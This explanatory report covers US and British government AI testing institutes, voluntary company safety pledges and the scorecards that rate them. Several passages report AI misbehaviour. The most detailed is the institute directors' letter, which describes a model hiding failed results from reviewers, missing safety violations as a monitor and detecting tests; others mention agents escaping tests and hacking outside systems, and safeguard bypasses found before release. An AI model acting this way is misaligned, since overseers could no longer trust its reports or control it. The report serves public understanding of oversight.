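Chris Fall replaced Burns, and the centre soon had competitors inside the government. That April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company limited who could use it. Officials who had shown little interest in AI testing now wanted to be involved. The office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, discussed a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). If the dates in Reuters' October report are right, Lutnick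 had already invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. Later in May the Commerce Department removed details of the new company agreements from its website without explanation.

### The halt to public reports

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. In it, he asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. He also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks to design a classified testing process. The NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the results.

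A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials feared that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some in the administration also thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

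Secrecy has a reasonable defence, since a detailed report on how a model found a flaw in a power grid's software could help someone attack the grid. But testers can publish the result without the method, and a general halt to publication also hides findings that would not help an attacker.

The first public objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, two months before the congressional questions that ABC News mentions. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, supported a large role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Someone concerned mainly about competition with China could therefore want the same reports as someone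 who feared American models.

### Tests that decided nothing

By early summer the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on these decisions, although the centre should have been important to them. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and his former AI adviser, David Sacks.

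Transformer's main funder also funds AI safety work, and much of this account relies on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. But other evidence supports it. When the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The companies' safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT 5.6 credit British government testers with finding several vulnerabilities but do not credit the American centre with any, though it may have found some and kept quiet about them.

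Fall resigned on 20 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It still had not named one in November. Arvind Raman, who became NIST's director three weeks before Fall resigned, has been running both NIST and the centre.

### Closer to the president

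In October, shortly after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, he announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). A week later, a plan became public to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, former officials were describing the informal reporting that has worried critics most.

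Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Her concern is understandable, because staff who work for the president's advisers will find it awkward to announce that a model is dangerous if he has personally approved its release.

The export-control episode gives some support to the hope that being closer to decision-makers will make the centre more prominent, because the testers in that case were independent enough but too far from the people making the decision. A tester who reports to Cairncross might at least be present when such decisions are made. There is less reason to expect more money, because Congress sets the budget and some of the legislators who want to raise it also want the centre to work in public.

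### The bill to write it into law

Under Biden, Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young first tried to write the institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* announced that the committee had approved their bill, in a voice vote that MeriTalk dates to 2024. The bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended. Cantwell and Young introduced a new version in February 2026, which the Office of Senator Young (2026) said reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the centre's "pro-innovation rebranding". The sponsors had kept their aim but adopted the new administration's language, which was probably wise.

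The House bill, Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, has moved further this year. The Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, one week after its introduction. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but feared that a fight over it would slow the bill. According to Transformer, House rules currently prevent such a bill from going above $20 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so the centre would still need an appropriation each year.

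AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the bill, lists no action after the committee's vote. Neither the House nor the Senate had passed a bill to establish the centre by mid-November. Unless both chambers agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the House bill to let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". That seems right, though a permanent legal basis would also make it easier to recruit people who want a secure job. The bill requires a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Department of Energy also has supercomputers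 and experience with nuclear secrets.

### How much did criticism cause?

Trump's return to office explains most of what happened in 2025. He had promised to repeal Biden's order, and a new government usually wants to rebrand its predecessor's projects. Lutnick used the critics' language of censorship and regulation, but he would probably have renamed the institute without their criticism. The critics seem to have had little influence on the tests.

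Public criticism is harder to blame for the decline in 2026. The centre lost a director over the dispute with Anthropic. Mythos then made AI testing important enough that more powerful officials wanted control of it, and the fear of helping attackers gave them a reason to stop the reports. Most of the centre's public critics that year wanted it to have more money and freedom, so they hardly caused its loss of independence, though they failed to prevent it.

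Supporters of the bill tend to blame the lack of a statute, which did allow Lutnick to rename the institute and rewrite its mission without a vote. A statute would have helped less in 2026, because presidents and secretaries routinely choose the heads of agencies that Congress created, and they can keep an agency's findings secret unless the law requires publication. Lawfare notes that the NSA's AI Security Center has had a basis in statute for longer, and Trump's June order gave the NSA a leading role. But the NSA also has a huge staff, secure facilities and a director with direct access to the White House, which probably mattered more than the center's short provision in a defence act.

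Criticism may have helped to restart some of the centre's publishing. NIST lists several newer items from the centre under its latest name, so the Associated Press was too sweeping when it described the centre in November as having stopped publishing its research. The items include practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. Another concerns GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, two months after the halt.

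Budd had asked for more published research and praised the centre's work on Chinese models, so these items match his request fairly well. But the Journal had described the halt as a pause while the June order was being introduced, so some publishing might have resumed anyway. None of these items is a test of an American model.

### Who tests American models now

The centre has declined but not collapsed. It still tests models and, counting the loan, has slightly more money than before. But it is less independent, and outsiders can learn less from its work. The government may know as much as ever about the most capable American models, while the public has to rely on the companies, on evaluators the companies choose and on what Britain's institute reveals.

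Other parts of the US government can't easily fill that gap. The June order put the NSA and its partners in charge of a process that is classified by design. In July, NIST itself launched an AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on data that others do not have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That might produce useful public scores, but measuring how well a model performs is different from looking for ways it could cause a disaster.

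Obernolte and Trahan would give part of the job to private auditors. Their June draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license organisations to audit AI companies. Each large developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. They have since introduced a separate bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

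The Federation of American Scientists goes further in its proposal for an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, by Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. AI companies that chose to take part would pay fees into a common system. Auditors would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of being hired again. England's Audit Commission protected its auditors in a similar way, by appointing them to councils that might have chosen more lenient ones.

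Garcia and Siegel Singh think private auditors are necessary partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. That is a good reason to keep the tests themselves outside the government, but the federal clearinghouse they propose would be open to some of the same political pressure. An administration that removed a director over his former employer might also try to influence who audits Anthropic.

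The voluntary fees are a further difficulty, because a developer with something to hide could stay out. Responsible Care attracted some of the chemical industry's heavier polluters when membership involved no outside inspection. A clearinghouse that sent in auditors the company had not chosen would be much less attractive to such a developer.

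## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff than its declining American counterpart, and it is more outspoken in public. But no statute protects it either, and companies have no legal duty to show it anything.

### An institute without a statute

The institute began as a taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million in April 2023. Its specialists would study the most capable AI models from inside government. That November, during the week of the Bletchley summit, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. They didn't need Parliament's approval, because the institute is not a separate legal body. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants and its money comes from a minister's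 budget.

A bill would probably have taken a year or more. The UK government also argued at the time that it needed to understand AI better before it could write effective rules for it, and that only governments could run tests that draw on national security secrets.

The institute had about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and "over a hundred" by 2026, the latter figure coming from the AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Its budget is around $80 million a year, if ABC News's comparison with the American centre is right. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it has recruited well despite paying less than AI companies, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Several other countries' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

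The institute also survived a change of government, which is when David Lewis found American agencies most at risk. Labour had not opposed the institute and, after winning the July 2024 election, planned to strengthen it. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government never introduced that bill.

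The institute therefore still tests models by agreement with the companies, which decide what to share and when. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the leading companies before they released their models. Its access has clearly improved since its first months, when three of the four major developers reportedly held back their models.

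### Critics who want it to have powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute said in 2024 that the AI Security Institute needed compulsory access to models and the power to block unsafe releases, and this has become the standard criticism. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the AI Security Institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Labour should keep its 2024 manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. He says the case for regulation in 2024 rested on what AI might do one day, but Anthropic's Mythos has since provided evidence by finding thousands of new security flaws.

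These critics want the institute to do more, and they mostly blame the government for denying it the tools. They therefore threaten the institute less than Republican critics threatened its American counterpart.

MPs raised the complaint in the Commons on 20 May 2026, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, said the institute's tests had not prevented Elon Musk's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal, that the government would enforce the law, and that conversations about further policy were continuing. Another MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough when scientists compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons. Narayan pointed to laws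 that apply when somebody uses an AI system, and to new powers over chatbots.

Dodds had a good argument for regulation but an awkward example, because the institute concentrates on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and a ban on making such images doesn't depend on testing the model first. Narayan's answer is weaker for the dangers the institute does study. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, a law on how people use the model may apply only after the harm is done.

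### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services.

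Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the narrower remit left out harms to people and society that the AI Security Institute had earlier promised to study. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, also criticised the change. Its researchers have argued that commercial AI models are too unreliable for military and security work. A testing body that works closely with security agencies may find that harder to say, especially when its government is also looking for ways to use the models.

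Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change. In a letter to Parliament, he repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's later work mostly supports his claim of continuity. It kept studying whether models could escape human control, as a minister told the Lords in January 2026 in an exchange on Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. It also published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, a subject closer to its old interest in society than to national security.

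The critics were right about bias, which was dropped from the remit, but the change had little to do with their earlier complaints. It came days after the Paris AI summit, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation and both Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. A British minister who wanted American companies to keep sharing their models had good reason to drop a word the new administration disliked.

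The institute's international network later dropped the word "safety" from its name too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. "Measurement" fairly describes what the members can do together, since they can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on how governments should respond to the result. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the British one, often with British help.

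### The release of Fable 5

In the Lords on 16 June 2026, a member said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, including some that might have let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the model anyway, the member said, and the institute had no power to act on what it had found. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the government was then asked whether it would give the institute a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain.

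The minister did not say yes or no, but she confirmed that the institute had tested both models. She said it had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, to advise companies on protecting themselves. She also said sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors. When another member asked whether Anthropic was fixing the weakness, she spoke of the institute's "great relationships" with developers and said the institute published its findings so that others could act on them.

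This reply has some merit for what happens after a release. Hospitals and banks need to prepare for dangerous models regardless of British law, since attackers can use models from anywhere. But no sector regulator is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model should go on sale, and a failure in such a model's safeguards affects every sector at once.

The case for a blocking power also depends on what Anthropic did with the findings. Given enough time, testers can get round the safeguards of almost any model, so banning every model with a known weakness would rule out nearly all of them. A company might fix the worst flaws before launch and judge the rest tolerable. But Anthropic made this judgement about its own product, and the institute had no formal way to disagree.

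The United States had just shown what a government with legal powers can do. Another member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the two models from non-US citizens. American officials used export controls, which were written for other purposes, and by the time of the debate the models were unavailable worldwide. The British institute had examined the models beforehand, but the British government could only tell the Lords that it was in touch with Washington and "monitoring the situation closely".

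### An incident, a complaint and seventeen days without models

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and inherited the institute and an unfulfilled promise to legislate. In September, the institute faced trouble from three sources.

On 7 September the government informed Parliament, in written statement HCWS314, of an incident in the institute's own testing. The institute examines whether companies can keep their models under control, so a failure in its own tests matters for its credibility as well as for safety. The incident also complicates the case for giving the institute more access, because anyone testing the most capable models needs containment as good as the developers'.

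The same day, Liam Byrne, the Labour chairman of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote, and demanded an answer by 15 September.

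The dispute about a diary was small, but it exposed a weakness in the institute's position. Parliament has given the institute no statutory duties against which MPs can judge its performance, so they have to rely on ministers and on the institute's willingness to appear before them. Byrne sent a copy of his letter to Narayan. He was asking for the institute to be accountable to someone, whereas its British critics usually ask for it to have more power over companies.

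The institute then lost access to new models. Politico reported on 24 September, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Burnham in the Commons about the Financial Times report, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

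Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that diplomacy restored access. The parliamentary questions and press reports may have made ministers more anxious to settle the matter, but the US Government decided whether to restore access.

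### New posts and new measures

The institute's leadership changed during the same weeks. Jade Leung, who had helped found it, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. There is no sign that she gave up the jobs because of criticism. But the institute lost a chief technology officer who also advised the prime minister, and it had to rely on others for that influence.

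Burnham had meanwhile given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan announced that the government would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also consider whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, against AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would plan for emergencies involving AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such emergencies could spread faster than those governments usually prepare for.

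The institute published technical guidance that afternoon on gaps in how developers train and test their models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Narayan wanted the guidance to start the institute's work on international technical standards. He told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored him.

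Narayan compared the moment with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but it works against his government, because the inspectors had an act of Parliament behind them and a right to enter the mills, while the institute still needs an invitation, despite having far more expertise than they did.

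### The letter of 29 November

The institute's most forceful public statement was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They told the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

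Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. They said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that they cited company figures, including Anthropic's statement that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

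The directors also described their own tests of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the testers used it to check records of AI behaviour for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of the records, and in 51% when it could also read the reasoning of the model it was checking. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. These results matter because developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

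AI systems' hacking ability was also growing faster. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute found the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and stronger models released since then were improving even faster.

The passages that reached the press are warnings rather than requests for new powers. The requests came from Burnham. He had the letter published on 30 November, the day he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles he wanted other countries to accept:

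- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hoped to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He offered the institute's help to other governments and promised that the institute would publish details of possible international standards before the G20's December meeting in Miami. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. His office did not say how much of this money the institute would get.

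### What the government was responding to

Little of this looks like an answer to the institute's critics. A suspected AI-assisted attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in the week before Burnham's announcement, and officials had counted more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those events and the letter explain the timing much better than the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 report does. The AI minister's cabinet seat came from a new prime minister with a strong interest in AI.

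Critics probably had more influence on the October measures. Campaigners and MPs had been asking for compulsory incident reporting, and the government agreed to examine something close to it. But Narayan introduced the measures by citing the "extraordinary predictions" that companies and their employees had made in recent weeks. AI agents had also escaped from tests and entered outside systems that summer, so the government would likely have made some plan for such incidents even without a campaign.

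The critics mainly wanted the institute to have power over model access and release, and so far they have won none of it. They have not visibly harmed the institute either. Its influence grew during the year in which MPs and peers questioned its position most sharply. They mostly blamed ministers for its weakness, so the easiest way for a minister to answer them was to praise the institute and give it more to do.

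That solution has limits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing before the letter, suggested that the institute rely less on testing models before release. It could, for example, help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and do more research on verifying developers' claims. They warned against overstretching its technical staff. Their proposal would make the institute partly responsible for the success of an industry whose standards it would help to set. This would be a mild version of the conflict that damaged the US Atomic Energy Commission.

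### Publishing bad news about a company that can say no

The institute was cautious at first about exposing the companies it depends on. In its first large set of published results, in May 2024, it identified five companies' models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which had done badly. It has since become much more open. It named the models in its joint tests with the Americans later that year, and the directors' letter gave unflattering results for one of the world's most prominent AI products.

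Companies probably accept this for some of the same reasons that they defend the American centre. The only serious interruption to access so far came from the White House, which wanted American agencies to go first, and there is no evidence that an unwelcome British report provoked it. The fear that the institute will lose access if it speaks plainly therefore looks somewhat exaggerated.

Dependence on AI companies may still affect what the institute publishes. Outsiders can't see which reports it holds back or softens, but they can compare its reports on closed models with those on open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer, so the institute doesn't risk losing access by criticising one. It has published results naming two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched the hacking abilities of closed models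 released four to seven months earlier. If its reports on closed models became noticeably vaguer than its reports on open ones, dependence on the companies would be a likely reason.

A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but it would not have solved the problem in September. British law would have required American companies to hand over their models while the White House was asking them to wait, and most would probably have done what the White House asked. A power to block releases would be limited in a similar way, because criminals abroad could still use a model against British hospitals even if Britain kept it off its own market. The strongest argument for the power is that the companies would not want to lose the British market, so even a possible delay might make them fix more of the problems the institute finds.

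The institute could also lose some of its present advantages if it had legal powers over developers. Developers now share research with its staff as well as finished models, and they might communicate through lawyers instead if every conversation could lead to a ban. Ministers have a reasonable case for keeping the researchers separate from whoever enforces the rules, but that case supports creating a regulator alongside the institute, which they have not done either.

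### A promise without a bill

Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto and repeated the promise in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. By the start of December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to give the institute a statutory footing, a right to examine models or a power to stop a release. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

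The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres and large IT suppliers under tougher security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help the organisations that AI-assisted hackers attack. The measures ministers have announced would not let the institute demand a model from a developer, although the bill is sometimes confused with the missing law.

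On 18 November, Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, increased the pressure with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. They include the lack of statutory powers over access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a "power to stop", as well as weak controls on models that companies use internally. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party.

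Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so ministers have until about mid-January 2027. Burnham's announcement came on 30 November, twelve days after the report. It adopted two of the report's themes, independent checking and incident reporting, as principles for an international agreement. He asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help in testing their models, though they can still refuse it.

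## Company pledges to governments and the outsiders who score them

Under Burnham's principles, AI companies should disclose risks and let independent experts check how they manage them. Most leading companies had already promised governments something similar, at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Outsiders have since tried to work out which promises the companies kept.

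### Two sets of promises

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run a copy. They would also help outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

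Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as a step companies could take while the administration worked on regulation.

Nobody could enforce the pledges, because a president can't fine a company for breaking a promise that isn't written into law. They set no deadlines or penalties. They called for some outside oversight, but the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a new model that only matched the best was arguably exempt. The Federal Trade Commission can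 pursue companies that deceive consumers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise as loose as "protecting children".

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that point. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

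Each company still chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. Critics noticed this immediately, partly because Britain's institute was reportedly still waiting for most of the access developers had promised it. When Computer Weekly raised the point with the British government for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, officials answered that the new agreements "speak for themselves".

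The deadline did prompt some companies to publish safety policies. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies with published policies, while the number of signatories had grown to twenty. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories without one, and they drew much less criticism than Google and xAI did for being late.

### A score for every company

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House pledges, published two years after the first companies signed them. It turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledges' own words. For example, the pledge to study harms to society became four questions, on whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children.

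A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. The two gave the same answer 76% of the time. That rate is respectable, but the remaining disagreements between people who had studied the pledges closely are a sign of how vaguely the White House had written them.

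The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better.

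| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Study harms to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers before release | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

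The highest figure is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and got the points for having nothing to label. The lowest figure, for protecting model weights, depends on Palantir's score. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, but the paper's summary gives it zero and puts the average at 17%. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies showed no public evidence of keeping that promise.

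Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, and they did so through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The pledge to inform governments therefore depended heavily on an institution that also had no statutory basis.

### What public evidence can miss

A company that did the work but didn't disclose it scored zero. Only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish, so companies could stay silent about the other seven without breaking them. The scores are least reliable for model weight security, the weakest area in the study, because companies have a reason to withhold details that might help a thief. But at least one company had publicly met each of the security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

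High scores can mislead too. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, although encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of some of that abuse. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but they already had a reason to do so because they were trying to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done to keep each pledge.

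Public documents are also unlikely to reveal an argument inside a company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had ranked first in the 2025 table, and one of the five points it missed was for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Those teams may not have given the warnings, but a high overall score conceals this kind of weakness.

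The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, uses expert judgement as well as a checklist. For its *AI Safety Index*, independent specialists review evidence on each company, including questionnaire answers from those that chose to respond, and give letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got D or slightly worse. No company scored above D on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans.

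Meta's two results show how much a company's score depends on the questions asked. Meta scored 67% against the White House pledges, well above average, but got a D from the institute's panel, which gave more weight to catastrophic risks. Companies can reasonably object that the institute has a cause to promote, but both assessments ranked the same three developers above the rest.

### Google's missing model card

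Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. TechCrunch raised the omission on 3 April. Although members of the public could already use the model, Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

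The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long and did not mention Google's safety framework. Wildeford, who wrote the essay on voluntary commitments, told TechCrunch that the card was too sparse for anyone to verify whether Google was keeping its promises. A fuller version at the end of April included results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was honouring them, and confirmed that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the public release.

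It is debatable whether Google broke a promise, because neither set of pledges gave a deadline for publishing a report. But the delay defeated much of the purpose, since the safety report came three weeks late and couldn't help anyone decide whether to use the model in those weeks. Google's first response in April was mainly to supply a document.

Google did better when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It published a model card and a separate report on the tests its safety framework requires, and it said that Britain's institute had received early access. This was close enough to what the critics had asked for to suggest that they had some influence. However, Google had also signed the EU's code of practice that summer, and California had passed a law that would soon make prompt reports compulsory.

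### xAI's missed deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline only in a formal sense. It published an eight-page draft framework on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. The draft applied to unspecified future models, which left out the ones people were using. xAI promised a revised version within three months.

xAI missed that deadline, 10 May, and made no statement. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it on 13 May. In July xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, which Boaz Barak, a researcher at its rival OpenAI, called irresponsible. On 20 August xAI published a finished framework, more than three months after its own deadline, and a model card for Grok 4, six weeks after the model's release.

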